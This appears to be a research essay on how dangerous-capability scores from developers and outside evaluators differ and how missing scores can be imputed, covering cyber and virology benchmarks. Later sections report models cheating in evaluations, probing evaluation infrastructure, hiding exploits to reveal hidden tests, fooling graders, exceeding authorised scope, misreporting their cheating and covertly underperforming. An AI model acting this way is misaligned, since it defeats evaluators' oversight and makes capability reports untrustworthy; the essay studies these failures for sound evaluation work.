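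Success on these tests makes a corrupted download or badly wrong settings unlikely. But each science or mathematics question needs only one answer, whereas an ExploitBench task can take up to 300 messages in which the model issues commands and reads the output. A setup that handles single answers correctly could still garble commands or lose the model's earlier reasoning.

Small faults also add up over a long task. Suppose compression raises the chance of a fatal mistake from 0.5% to 1% per step. On single-answer questions like those in GPQA-Diamond, where the standard error is two points, this half-point difference would be too small to detect. Over 100 steps, the chance of finishing would fall from 61% (0.995^100) to 37% (0.99^100).

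CAISI's other results suggest that the distinction matters. Its scores on SWE-Bench Verified, where models repair real software, tend to be lower than other evaluators' scores, probably because of differences in prompts, harness and budget. Reproducing a published score on a task with many steps would therefore be a better check for cyber tests, but Z.ai published no cyber score for CAISI to reproduce.

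### DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K3

CAISI (2026) found DeepSeek V4 Pro less capable than the developer's own choice of benchmarks suggested. The model was about as capable as the two-month-old Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 on the benchmarks DeepSeek selected, but similar to the eight-month-old GPT-5 on CAISI's suite. CAISI had committed to its list of nine benchmarks before seeing the results. Two of them were not public, so the model was less likely to have trained on those two.

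CAISI checked this setup only by reproducing the GPQA-Diamond score, so a fault in how the model used tools could explain some of the difference. It is unlikely to explain all of it, because DeepSeek V4 Pro also trailed Opus 4.6 by 17 points on a set of abstract puzzles, which do not depend on running commands over many steps.

There was less evidence on Kimi K3 at first. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on 23 July, a few days before Moonshot planned to release the weights, and the way the model was hosted limited which tests the institutes could run. Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench. The institutes estimated its overall cyber capability from that benchmark alone and gave the estimate a wider interval than those for other models.

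Even the wider interval may be too narrow. It accounts for the small number of tasks, but not for the fact that all 41 concern the same piece of software, and a model could be unusually good or bad at attacking browsers. The institutes had one other result, from The Last Ones, AISI's simulated corporate network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. GLM-5.2 averaged 11 steps, and the leading US models averaged 28.5.

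The same assessment gives GLM-5.2 a score of 24% on ExploitBench, compared with 21.4% in CAISI's report earlier that month. The difference is a little larger than chance would usually produce, so evaluations of the same model may not give the same score.

Moonshot later released Kimi K3's weights, which let evaluators run more tests. Irregular ran its own copy for *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* and recorded the first success by an open-weight model on its long attack scenarios. But Kimi K3 solved none of the tasks in FrontierCyber, Irregular's hardest set.

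### Measuring the gap in months

Evaluators often express an open-weight model's capability as a lag behind the closed frontier. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) puts the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. AISI looks for a closed frontier model with comparable results and subtracts the release dates. If *o* is the open model, *c* the matching closed model and *t* the release date, then

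lag = t(o) − t(c)

CAISI instead estimates one ability level for each model, then fits one straight line through the record-setting US models and another through the record-setting Chinese models. The lag is the horizontal distance between the lines. This method depends less on any single match, but it assumes steady progress.

How far open-weight models lag behind the frontier depends on the test. GLM-5.2 matched a four-month-old model on AISI's narrow tasks, but on the network The Last Ones it matched only Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months old. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse on that network than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months old and had not been at the frontier in cyber even when it was released, so DeepSeek's lag there must be more than seven months, outside AISI's headline range. AISI gives its networks less weight than the narrow tasks because it has only a few networks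 and a model may stall on them from poor planning as well as from a lack of hacking skill.

Matching also involves judgement. AISI treats DeepSeek V4 Pro as comparable to Opus 4.5 on the narrow tasks, which gives a lag of five months. The newsletter Import AI (2026) places it between Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, which would make the lag five to eight months.

The lag between open and closed models can help estimate a missing result when nobody has tested an open model. For example, before the joint assessment, we could have estimated Kimi K3's progress on The Last Ones from the results of two other models. Opus 4.6, which is about five months older than Kimi K3, had averaged 16 steps. GLM-5.2, which had done about as well as the older Opus 4.5, had averaged 11. An estimate of 11 to 16 steps would have been slightly too low, since Kimi K3 averaged 17.

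The same reasoning is much less reliable for estimating a new closed model's score from an open one, because closed models can improve very little or a great deal in a few months. GLM-5.2 came out four months after the closed model it matched. In between, Anthropic and OpenAI released Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which brought some of the largest jumps in cyber capability AISI had seen. AISI also warns against applying its cyber results to other capabilities, so the lag cannot be used to estimate a missing biology result.

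The newest results may point to a smaller difference. *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей*, a Russian news report from The Geek, describes Vals AI's tests on simulated corporate networks. An open DeepSeek model completed 73% of the tasks, against 81% for Daybreak, a cyber model OpenAI offers only to trusted partners. Because both the models and the tests are new, it is hard to tell how much of the narrowing comes from DeepSeek's progress.

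### Open models as stand-ins for closed ones

We could also estimate a closed model's missing result by running the dangerous capability test on an open-weight model with matching public scores and using that result. This is appealing because anyone can do it. It works only if the two models had similar training, use tools equally well and refuse the same requests, and if, given those similarities, similar public scores mean similar dangerous capability.

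We can try the method on a closed model whose cyber scores are known. The table uses Z.ai's card for GLM-5.3 and the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of nine evaluations, as reported in *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

| Test | Kimi K3 (open) | GLM-5.3 (open) | GPT-5.6 Sol (closed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index | 60 | 60 | 61 |
| Terminal Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 88.3% | 88.2% | 88.8% |
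| CyberGym | 80.0% | 84.5% | 83.6% |
| ExploitBench | 32.2% | 54.4% | 76.5% |

Both open models closely match GPT-5.6 Sol on the first two rows, but not on ExploitBench. If Sol's CyberGym score were missing, either model would give an estimate within four points of the true value. For ExploitBench, the estimate would be 22 points too low using GLM-5.3 and 44 points too low using Kimi K3. The developers and evaluators may have used different setups, but that is unlikely to explain why the errors are so much larger on ExploitBench than on CyberGym.

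Differences in training are a more likely cause. GLM-5.3 and GLM-5.2 share the same base model, and Z.ai attributes all of the newer model's gains to further training, which included practice at finding vulnerabilities. That training raised the CyberGym score by 7 points and the ExploitBench score by 30. The gains also differ in logits, at 0.5 and 1.3. Outsiders rarely know how much of this practice a closed model has had.

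Developers can also make a model less capable in a dangerous domain, for example by removing virology papers from its training data. AISI reported in October 2026 that filtering the training data of open-weight protein models reduced the targeted capabilities effectively and selectively, though further training might undo this. These are specialised biology models, but if the result also holds for language models, similar science scores for an open-weight model and a closed one would not show whether the closed model's training data had been filtered.

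Some open models may be partly distilled from the closed models they resemble, meaning that developers trained them on the closed models' outputs. The Decoder suggests distillation as a possible reason for Kimi K3's weak exploit results, since a distilled model might copy common skills better than rare ones. Dualuse's *Chinese models are sometimes better even if distilled* gives some evidence against a general rule. It reports that GLM-5.1, allegedly distilled from Opus 4.6, beat Opus 4.6 on a private set of ten hacking scenarios. Using GLM-5.1 as a stand-in there would have overestimated Opus 4.6.

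Tool use is another weak point. Irregular found that GLM-5.2 had technical depth comparable to GPT-5.2, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on short tasks but solved none of the long attack scenarios, where those three did better. Matching models on tool use would not solve the problem either, because GLM-5.3 scored slightly below Opus 4.8 on Toolathlon, a general tool-use test, but 14 points above it on ExploitBench.

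The assumption about refusals often fails too. GLM-5.2 refused none of the ten ExploitBench tasks that CAISI used to test safeguards, although it refused most openly malicious requests. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the US models did. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, GLM-5.2 also refused none of the cyber and biology tasks in tests by the nonprofit SaferAI. If the developer of a closed model tested it with refusals in place, an open stand-in that refuses less could make the estimate too high.

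If the developer tested a helpful-only version, the estimate could instead be too low, because the stand-in may still refuse some questions. People with access to the weights can remove refusals, so a score from a version that still refuses may understate what the open model can do. CAISI did not test any versions with refusals removed.

Stand-ins are more useful when the tests used to match the models resemble the missing one. DeepSeek V4 Pro was within two points of Opus 4.6 on both of CAISI's science benchmarks but 14 points behind on CTF-Archive. GPT-5.4 mini matched DeepSeek more closely on software engineering, within three points on both benchmarks, and both models scored 32% on CTF-Archive. This is only one pair, and CAISI estimated DeepSeek's CTF-Archive score from a subset of the challenges. Still, it suggests choosing a stand-in for a missing cyber score by its results on long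 software tasks, after checking the method on several closed models with known cyber scores.

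## Why two evaluators get different scores from the same model

To estimate one evaluator's score from another's, we need to know how much two scores for the same model usually differ. They can differ a lot even when the same evaluator produced both. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) includes results from AISI, SecureBio and Irregular that differ from the same groups' results in other publications.

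| Evaluator and test | Model | GPT-5.6 card | Other publications |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, expert hacking tasks | GPT-5.5 | 85.0% | 66.7% and 71.4% (earlier) |
| SecureBio, World Class Bio | GPT-5.5 | 59.7% | 53.2% (earlier) |
| Irregular, FrontierCyber | GPT-5.6 Sol | 19 of 197 (10%) | 34 of 226 (15%) (later) |
| Irregular, short vulnerability research tasks | GPT-5.6 Sol | 91% | 85% (later) |

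Chance and changes to the tasks explain some of the difference in scores. AISI's margins of error on its expert tasks are 12 to 16 points. Its earlier percentages are consistent with 105 attempts, but its later score of 85.0% is not, so AISI probably changed the tasks or the number of attempts. Irregular could not run every FrontierCyber challenge each time because some devices were unavailable. The 29 extra challenges in the later run probably don't explain the higher score, because GPT-5.6 Sol would have had to solve 15 of them, and it solved only 19 of the first 197. A five-point difference between two evaluators may therefore be no larger than the difference between two runs by the same evaluator.

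### Prompt, harness and answer format

The same model can get different scores with different prompts. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on 143 competition mathematics problems, using a prompt from Z.ai that asks for an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence level. Without the prompt, scores were 5 to 10% lower. CAISI does not explain why, but the prompt may lead the model to write out its working and make the final answer easier for the grader to find. On one of the three problem sets, GLM-5.2 scored 97.8% with the prompt, so a drop of that size would raise the share of wrong answers from about 2% to between 7% and 12%. Outside evaluators who lack the developer's prompt will usually get a score that is too low, and they can fix this only if the developer publishes the prompt, as Z.ai did.

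The harness matters most on long tasks. CAISI's scores on SWE-bench Verified tend to be lower than other evaluators'. CAISI ran that benchmark with a general-purpose agent and half the token budget it allowed on its other software test. It does not estimate the size of the gap. For ExploitBench, CAISI tuned the harness to closely match the benchmark's public version, and its scores were only 3.0 points lower for GLM-5.2 and 1.9 points lower for Claude Opus 4.8 than those in Z.ai's card for GLM-5.3.

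The harness (the software a model runs in) may not affect scores on single-answer questions. SecureBio reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 54% on the Virology Capabilities Test without Codex, OpenAI's software for running its models as coding agents. OpenAI's system card gives 53.5% for SecureBio's strongest reported configuration on that test. Codex therefore did not raise the score, unless the card omits the Codex runs.

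The answer format had a much larger effect on virology scores. OpenAI's easier format put its scores 15 points above SecureBio's for o3 and 24 points above for o1. OpenAI now uses SecureBio's format, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 55.5% on OpenAI's test, 2 points above SecureBio's figure. The two question sets are not identical, and a single run on a set of this size has a standard error of nearly 3 points, so the remaining difference could be chance.

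### Tokens, attempts and reasoning effort

A model that runs out of tokens fails a task it might have finished. Under AISI's cap of 2.5 million tokens per task, GPT-5.5 succeeded every time on five of the six longest time-horizon tasks. Without the cap, it also solved the sixth on every attempt. AISI also expects that models would do better on the simulated networks with more than the 100 million tokens it allows there. Recent models benefit most from a larger budget, so a fixed cap lowers their scores more than those of older models. An adjustment estimated from older anchor models would be too small for a new model.

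Evaluators also count tokens differently. CAISI uses a weighted total in which output tokens count in full, distinct input tokens count at 23%, and all input tokens together count at another 2%. Suppose a model writes 200,000 tokens and reads 300,000 distinct ones, but the harness resends the conversation at every step, so that the total input is 20 million. CAISI's count would be

200,000 + 0.23 × 300,000 + 0.02 × 20,000,000 = 669,000

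This is well within CAISI's limit of 1 million for CTF-Archive. If AISI's cap counts repeated input in full, the same run would exceed it about eightfold. Someone comparing the two published limits would wrongly conclude that AISI was more generous.

Allowing several attempts raises a score if the evaluator counts the best result. On ExploitBench, OpenAI credits the model with a milestone if any of five runs reached it. CAISI's standard errors on the same benchmark are about the size we would expect if it averaged three runs. If it did, OpenAI's method would produce a higher score even from the same runs.

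Converting between the two kinds of score requires results for each task. GPT-5.5 averaged 66.7% on AISI's expert tasks and solved 90.5% of them at least once in five attempts. If every task had been equally hard and every attempt independent, the second figure would have been 1 − (1 − 0.667)^5, or 99.6%. It was lower because the model failed some tasks on all five attempts.

Evaluators can also use different levels of reasoning effort, the amount of thinking a model does before it answers. SecureBio ran its knowledge tests of GPT-5.5 at "xhigh" effort. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI plots scores at several effort levels. An outsider who knows the level used in an outside test can find OpenAI's score at that level, but will usually have to estimate it from the plot because the card doesn't tabulate the values for most of the curves. For ExploitGym, which tests whether models can turn known flaws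 into working exploits, OpenAI also shows results under both two-hour and six-hour limits.

Higher effort usually raises a model's score, but it can also lower it. On PostTrainBench Lite, which gives a model five hours to improve a smaller model by further training, OpenAI found that models at higher effort sometimes optimised too narrowly for the evaluation and did worse. An outside score at maximum effort is therefore not always the highest available.

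### Different versions under one name

AISI's two rounds of tests on Claude Mythos Preview show how much a score can change between checkpoints. The later checkpoint completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 for the earlier one. That difference is weak evidence on its own, because two equally capable checkpoints would differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time. But only the later checkpoint finished Cooling Tower, and AISI found its cyber results stronger overall. AISI concludes that later iterations of the same model can meaningfully change its estimates of frontier capability.

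The direction of the bias depends on who tested first. Outside evaluators who test an early checkpoint will usually report lower scores than a developer who tests the final model. Evaluators who retest the model after an update may report higher scores than the developer did at launch.

A model's name does not always identify its version. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) states that since 6 August, "GPT-5.6 Sol" has referred to one model in ChatGPT and an older one, from July, in Codex and ChatGPT Work. OpenAI also takes the comparison scores in its cards from the latest versions of older models, so they may differ from the scores at launch. An outsider who uses such a score as an anchor needs to know which version it describes, and a model name and release date may not be enough to tell.

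### Filters off, refusals on

Outside evaluators often ask developers to switch off system-level filters but leave the model's learned refusals in place. CAISI tested Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 this way. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* also excludes the cyber mitigations that OpenAI uses in deployment and warns against reading its results as a direct assessment of how people could misuse the released model.

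Safeguards on the public service block many of the answers testers need. When SecureBio checked GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards after its limited release, the model refused 66% of high-risk biology prompts and answered 99% of safe ones. Even with the filters off, learned refusals can take away anything from a few points to the entire score. On a test of reproducing biological AI tools from published papers, the launch candidate recovered 82% of the original tools' performance, close to the helpful-only version's 85%. But the launch candidate refused one sensitive agentic task outright.

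Developers and outsiders may also score refusals differently. On OpenAI's test of tacit laboratory knowledge, GPT-5.4 scored 65% before any adjustment and 83.8% when OpenAI counted every refusal as correct. The second figure is an upper bound, so a helpful-only model would probably score lower in an outside evaluation, even if the two tests were otherwise identical.

### How often models cheat

The conditions above mostly make outside scores too low, but cheating can make them too high. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) defines cheating as going outside a task's scope, or breaking its rules, to reach the goal by a shortcut. The definition does not require an intention to deceive.

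AISI used a language model to review the full record of each run in its cyber tests, including the tested model's reasoning where available. AISI refined this monitor several times to reduce false alarms, then checked how many known examples of cheating the monitor missed. Every model tested attempted to cheat in some runs, although nobody had prompted them to. They searched the internet for solutions, attacked systems other than the target, and probed the evaluation software for leaked answers. OpenAI's card gives AISI's rates as 12% of samples for GPT-5.6 Sol and 15% for GPT-5.5. AISI found no clear relationship between a model's capability and how often it attempted to cheat.

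These rates are minimums, since the monitor can miss cases. They also count attempts, most of which may fail, so they can't be subtracted from a score. AISI manually reviews the transcripts behind its published capability results and believes no successful cheating has inflated them. This makes its scores safer to use than those from an evaluator that relies on automatic grading alone.

The review is laborious because the obvious shortcuts do not work well. When AISI asked models about their behaviour, the models did not reliably admit to cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often did not mention the cheating either. Models can also be persistent. On one task that was accidentally impossible, GPT-5.6 Sol ran code on an external service to try to reach AISI's evaluation infrastructure, which set off a security alert.

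### Leaked answers and false successes

CAISI had earlier used a similar tool, followed by human review, to search its old test records for successful cheating. It published the results in late 2025 and found two kinds of cheating. Models either obtained solutions they should not have seen or satisfied the automatic grader without doing the task.

Cybench's 40 challenges come from past hacking competitions, and participants had posted walkthroughs online. CAISI found that GPT-5 used a walkthrough to solve a challenge in three cases, and o3 in one. The three cases would have added at most 7.5 points to GPT-5's score if CAISI had run each challenge once, and less with repeated runs. On the 498 software tasks of SWE-bench Verified, o3 twice looked up newer code that contained the fix, which was worth 0.4 points.

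The grader was easier to fool on CVE-Bench, where a model must exploit a particular known flaw in a web application. One task required a specially constructed request that would put the server into an endless loop. GPT-4o instead sent random data until the server stopped responding, and the grader accepted the result. Several other models also found ways around the intended flaw. CAISI's version had only 15 tasks, so a single false success could add almost 7 points. On SWE-bench Verified, o4-mini passed five tasks with code that satisfied the tests but clearly would not have worked as a real fix, which added 1 point to its score.

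CAISI judges that successful cheating was relatively rare on most of its benchmarks and that unsuccessful attempts were much more common. For example, models often tried to guess Cybench flags but never guessed correctly.

Two evaluators can get different scores because they check for false successes differently. In OpenAI's version of ExploitGym, a success counts only if an automated judge confirms that the model used the intended vulnerability. An outside evaluator who ran the same tasks without the judge would get a higher score if the model completed any of them another way.

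### One model, 11 hours or more than 270

METR set aside its time-horizon estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated in several ways. In one task, it hid exploits in intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that described the expected answer. METR had to decide how to count such runs.

Suppose a model attempts a task several times, with *s* honest successes, *f* honest failures and *c* runs in which it cheated. There are three ways to calculate its success rate, which gave very different 50% time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol:

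- Count cheating as failure, s/(s + f + c). This is METR's usual method and gave 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval of 5 to 40 hours.
- Discard the runs with cheating, s/(s + f). This gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours.
- Count cheating as success, (s + c)/(s + f + c). This gave more than 270 hours.

For example, if a model has three honest successes, three honest failures and four cheating runs, its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the cheating runs are discarded and 70% if cheating counts as success. The effect on the time horizon is larger because METR looks for the task length at which the success rate falls to 50%. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* explains that the tasks take people from a few minutes to a day. If a model still succeeds more than half the time on the longest tasks, METR has to estimate the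 time horizon by extending the curve past the data. Discarding the cheating runs left METR with no data for several informative long tasks.

If the model had never cheated, METR's estimate could have fallen anywhere between the results of the first and third methods, provided METR detected all the cheating. Transformer notes that 11.3 hours puts GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, so METR's usual method can also make a model look too weak, because some of the runs it counts as failures might have succeeded without cheating.

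One evaluator's cheating rate can't be used to correct another evaluator's scores. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had run on the same harness, while AISI found that the model attempted to cheat slightly less often than GPT-5.5. The two groups used different tasks, and METR believes that prompts and the exact wording of instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

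The problem may be smaller with newer models. OpenAI tested whether models exceed their intended scope when they face difficult or impossible tasks. It found that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* questions this evidence, partly because Astra may have recognised the test. That is a serious objection to the claim that Astra is better aligned, but it matters less for imputation. If Astra avoids cheating whenever it recognises a test, its scores on those tests are still free of cheating.

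### An error both evaluators would share

A model could also perform below its ability. thezvi's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* quotes OpenAI's finding that the model did worse work on some safety research without telling the user. If a model did this in dangerous capability tests, the developer's score and the outside score would probably both be too low. The two scores would still agree, so comparing them would not reveal the problem. An imputed score could then accurately estimate the developer's score but understate what the model can do.

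There is no direct evidence that Astra has deliberately underperformed in capability tests on its own initiative. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, a Chinese news report, OpenAI found no sign that the model was hiding its abilities to influence decisions about deployment. However, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra can underperform in evaluations without being detected when OpenAI instructs it to. Close agreement between two evaluators therefore doesn't rule out underperformance.

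### Whether outside scores are lower bounds

Evaluators often describe their results as minimums. AISI called its Zero Energy results "a floor, not a ceiling", as quoted in The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test*. Better tools or a larger budget might have raised them. Mathur reports that AISI ran the tests with the internet off, so leaked answers are unlikely to explain the models' success.

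The argument works only if missed ability outweighs false successes. Let *C* be the share of tasks a model could complete honestly under the best conditions, *e* the fraction of those that the evaluator's set-up brings out, and *f* the share of tasks that count as successes although the model did not earn them. The observed score is

S = eC + f

so *S* is a lower bound on *C* only if f ≤ (1 − e)C. If the model could complete 60% of the tasks and the set-up brings out nine-tenths of that, the score remains a lower bound with up to 6 points of false successes. If it could complete only 5%, half a point is enough to break the bound. Outside scores are therefore least reliable as lower bounds on the hardest tests, where a model has few honest successes and each false one matters more.

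An easier environment causes a different error, because the score may be correct for the test but too high for the situation the test is supposed to represent. The extra access in Zero Energy is one example. Its network was also small, with no cloud services or real users, which Help Net Security considers very unlike most organisations' networks. A model's success rate can vary greatly between simulated networks. OpenAI's card reports that GPT-5.6 Sol finished The Last Ones in 7 of 10 attempts. It never finished Doing Life, a range with more security hardening that AISI considers about as difficult overall, although it reached step 21 of 23 in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI later reported that it also failed every attempt at Zero Energy. Using the 70% from The Last Ones as a minimum for company networks in general would have overestimated the model's success on the other two.

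An outside score can be a sound lower bound on a model's capability and still be higher than the developer's score. The developer might score lower because it tested with refusals in place, used a smaller budget, or rejected more false successes than the outside evaluator did. I think an outside score is a reasonable minimum for capability under the tested conditions if the evaluator has reviewed the transcripts and blocked access to solutions. To estimate a missing developer score, it is better to start from the outside score and adjust for whichever of the following conditions differed.

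| Condition in the outside test | Likely error in the outside score | Measured size | Do the reports allow a correction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No developer prompt | Too low | 5–10% (GLM-5.2, mathematics) | Yes, if the developer publishes the prompt |
| Different harness | Often too low on long tasks | No gain from Codex on virology; no figure for SWE-bench Verified | Rarely |
| Stricter answer format | Too low | 15 points (o3) and 24 points (o1) | Yes, by matching formats |
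| Smaller token budget | Too low, especially for new models | One of six long tasks (GPT-5.5) | Partly; evaluators use different units |
| Average instead of best of five attempts | Too low | 24 points (GPT-5.5) | Only with results for each task |
| Lower reasoning effort | Usually too low | Varies by test | Partly, from OpenAI's curves |
| Earlier checkpoint | Usually too low | 3 against 6 successes in 10 (Mythos Preview) | Rarely; developers seldom describe the changes |
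| Refusals left on | Too low | From 3 points to the whole score (GPT-5.6 Sol) | Partly, if both versions have scores |
| Undetected cheating or leaked answers | Too high | 0.4 to 1 point on SWE-bench Verified; up to 7.5 on Cybench | Only after transcript review |
| Detected cheating | Depends on the counting rule | 11.3 to over 270 hours (GPT-5.6 Sol) | As a range |
| Easier environment | Too high for real targets | Not measured | No; AISI describes the faults but not their effect |
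| Deliberate underperformance | Both scores too low | Not measured in dangerous capability tests | No |

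## Putting outside and developer scores on one scale

Outsiders can measure the total difference between their scores and the developer's on anchor models, which have scores from both sides, and assume that it will be similar for the next model. This avoids having to correct a score separately for each condition that differed from the developer's test, which is rarely possible. The method works best when both sides ran the same test. Otherwise, outsiders also need a rule for how success on one test relates to success on the other.

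### The evaluator offset

For each anchor model *a*, we convert both scores to logits and subtract:

o(a) = logit D(a) − logit X(a)

The evaluator offset, ō, is the mean of these differences. To estimate the missing developer score of a new model *m*, we add the offset to the logit of its outside score and convert the result back to a percentage:

logit D(m) ≈ logit X(m) + ō

Working in logits keeps estimates between 0% and 100%. OpenAI, using an easier answer format, gave o1 a virology score of 59%, while SecureBio gave it 35%, a difference of 24 points or 0.98 logits. Adding 24 points to an outside score of 90% would give 114%, but adding 0.98 logits gives 96%. However, logits magnify small changes near 0% or 100%. In Irregular's tests, GPT-5.4's average success rate on long attack scenarios was 11% in OpenAI's card for that model and 9% in the later comparison with GPT-5.5 that thezvi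 quotes. That two-point difference is 0.22 logits, while a two-point difference near 50% is only 0.08.

The estimate also needs an uncertainty, which depends on how much the offset varies between anchors. If *s* is the standard deviation of the offsets and there are *n* anchors, the usual 95% interval for the new model's offset is

ō ± t · s · √(1 + 1/n)

The multiplier *t* is 12.7 for two anchors, 4.3 for three and 2.3 for ten. It is large with few anchors because two or three offsets can lie close together by chance. Suppose the offsets have a standard deviation of 0.1 logits, about 2.5 percentage points near the middle of the scale. For a score near 50%, the interval is then about ±33 points with two anchors, ±12 with three, ±8 with five and ±6 with ten.

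### Virology scores from OpenAI and SecureBio

OpenAI and SecureBio have both tested several generations of GPT models on virology troubleshooting, but few models have a usable score from both. In its system cards for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, OpenAI shows the scores in charts and states in the text only that every model beat the average expert's 22.1%. SecureBio published a score of 52.0% for GPT-5.5 and did not state one for GPT-5.4.

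For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI reports 55.5% from its own test and 53.5% from SecureBio's, an offset of +0.08 logits. OpenAI used 350 questions and SecureBio used 322. If the smaller set is part of the larger one, the extra 28 questions could account for the whole difference, but only if Sol answered about 22 of them correctly, a much higher rate than on the rest.

OpenAI had also moved to 322 questions by the time it tested GPT-6 Astra. Astra scored 55.8% before adjustment and 63.1% when OpenAI counted refusals as successes, so it refused about 7.3% of the questions. (The same rule implies that Astra refused 15% of the questions on OpenAI's protocol troubleshooting test. The figure would be 24% if the adjusted score covered only answered questions.) SecureBio usually corrects for refusals by excluding refused questions. Treating OpenAI's result the same way gives 55.8/0.927, or 60.2%, compared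 with SecureBio's 57.8%, for an offset of +0.10.

To test the method, suppose Astra's developer score were missing. Applying Sol's offset to SecureBio's 57.8% would give an estimate of 59.8%. That is within half a point of the score on answered questions, but four points above the unadjusted score and three points below the score that counts refusals as successes. Anyone filling in a missing result therefore has to decide which of the three scores they are estimating.

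The average of the two offsets puts GPT-5.5's score on OpenAI's test at about 54%, with an interval of 49% to 59%. We can check the central estimate against OpenAI's chart, but the interval is too narrow to trust because it depends on two offsets that happen to be nearly equal. With Astra's unadjusted score, the offsets would have been +0.08 and −0.08, and the interval would have been 15% to 87%.

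Some evidence suggests that the offset also changed between earlier generations. thezvi reads OpenAI's chart as showing a mild decline in virology from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, while SecureBio found that GPT-5.5 outscored every model it had tested. If GPT-5.4 was among those models, OpenAI's score fell while SecureBio's rose, so the offset shrank. But chance could explain a mild decline on 350 questions, and SecureBio tested pre-release checkpoints that OpenAI says differed slightly from the released model.

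Using older pairs would have made the prediction worse. o1 and o3 have an average offset of +0.79 because OpenAI was still using the easier format. Applying that offset to GPT-5.6 Sol gives a prediction of 72%, which is over 16 points too high.

### ExploitBench scores

CAISI and the developers both tested GLM-5.2 and Claude Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, the browser exploit benchmark, which gives two more pairs of scores. Anthropic ran all the Claude models itself and gave the results and transcripts to the ExploitBench team, who verified them.

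| Test | Model | Developer score | Outside score | Offset in logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology, easier format at OpenAI | o1 | 59% | 35% | +0.98 |
| Virology, easier format at OpenAI | o3 | 59% | 44% | +0.61 |
| Virology, same format | GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.5% | 53.5% | +0.08 |
| Virology, same format | GPT-6 Astra (answered questions) | 60.2% | 57.8% | +0.10 |
| ExploitBench | GLM-5.2 | 24.4% | 21.4% | +0.17 |
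| ExploitBench | Claude Mythos Preview | 61.9% | 57.2% | +0.19 |

Mythos Preview's 61.9% is its average of 9.90 out of 16 milestones, reported in The Decoder's *New benchmark shows Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 can develop real browser exploits*. The two ExploitBench offsets are close, although the developers and the scores are very different. This might suggest developers consistently get slightly higher scores from their models than CAISI does.

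The leaderboard result for GPT-5.5 doesn't fit this pattern. GPT-5.5 averaged 5.51 milestones, or 34.4%, while CAISI measured 40.7%, so the offset is −0.27. Anchoring on the other two models would have given an estimate of 45%, 11 points too high. It is unclear who ran GPT-5.5 for the leaderboard. If the benchmark's authors did, the result is not a developer score. OpenAI's own result might be higher than either figure, because OpenAI combines the milestones from five runs. A leaderboard can combine scores from several evaluators, so a single offset for the whole leaderboard would be wrong for some of its models.

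### Ability and difficulty

An offset doesn't help when the developer changes its test. GPT-5.5 scored 96% on OpenAI's professional capture-the-flag challenges. In the next card, OpenAI replaced these with 63 harder challenges, on which GPT-5.6 Sol scored 96.7% and GPT-5.5 scored lower. The 96% and 96.7% scores therefore don't show that the models were equally good.

Item response theory separates how able a model is from how difficult its test was. Psychologists developed it for exams, where students may answer different questions. CAISI uses the simplest version, in which model *i* has an ability θ(i), task *j* has a difficulty δ(j), and the probability of success is

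p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ(i) − δ(j)))

A model has a 50% chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals the model's ability. The chance of success depends only on the difference between the two, so an extra unit of ability multiplies the odds of success by the same factor on every task. CAISI estimates the abilities and difficulties together from a table of results. For its overall scale, the table covers 35 models and 15 benchmarks.

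CAISI reports ability on a scale where a 400-point increase multiplies the odds of success by ten, as in chess ratings. One logit is therefore about 174 points. If a model succeeds at a task 20% of the time, its odds are 1 to 4. A model rated 400 points higher has odds of 10 to 4 and succeeds 71% of the time.

The expected score on a benchmark is the average of *p* over its tasks, which makes it possible to impute a score from part of a test. This is how CAISI obtained DeepSeek V4 Pro's 32% on CTF-Archive. The calculation has four steps:

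1. Estimate each challenge's difficulty from the models that attempted it.
2. Estimate DeepSeek's ability from the tasks it attempted.
3. Calculate its probability of success on each remaining challenge.
4. Average the results over the whole benchmark.

An invented example shows why task difficulty matters. Half of a benchmark's tasks have a difficulty of 0 logits and the other half 3 logits. An evaluator runs a model only on the easy half, where it succeeds 60% of the time, so its ability is logit(0.6), or 0.41. Its chance of success on a hard task is 1/(1 + e^2.59), or 7%. The imputed score for the full benchmark is therefore about 33%, whereas carrying over the observed success rate would have given 60%.

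CAISI gives standard errors for its measured scores but none for DeepSeek's 32%. That figure should be more uncertain than a score from a complete run of the benchmark, because the estimated difficulties may be wrong and the untested challenges may suit DeepSeek better or worse than the tested ones.

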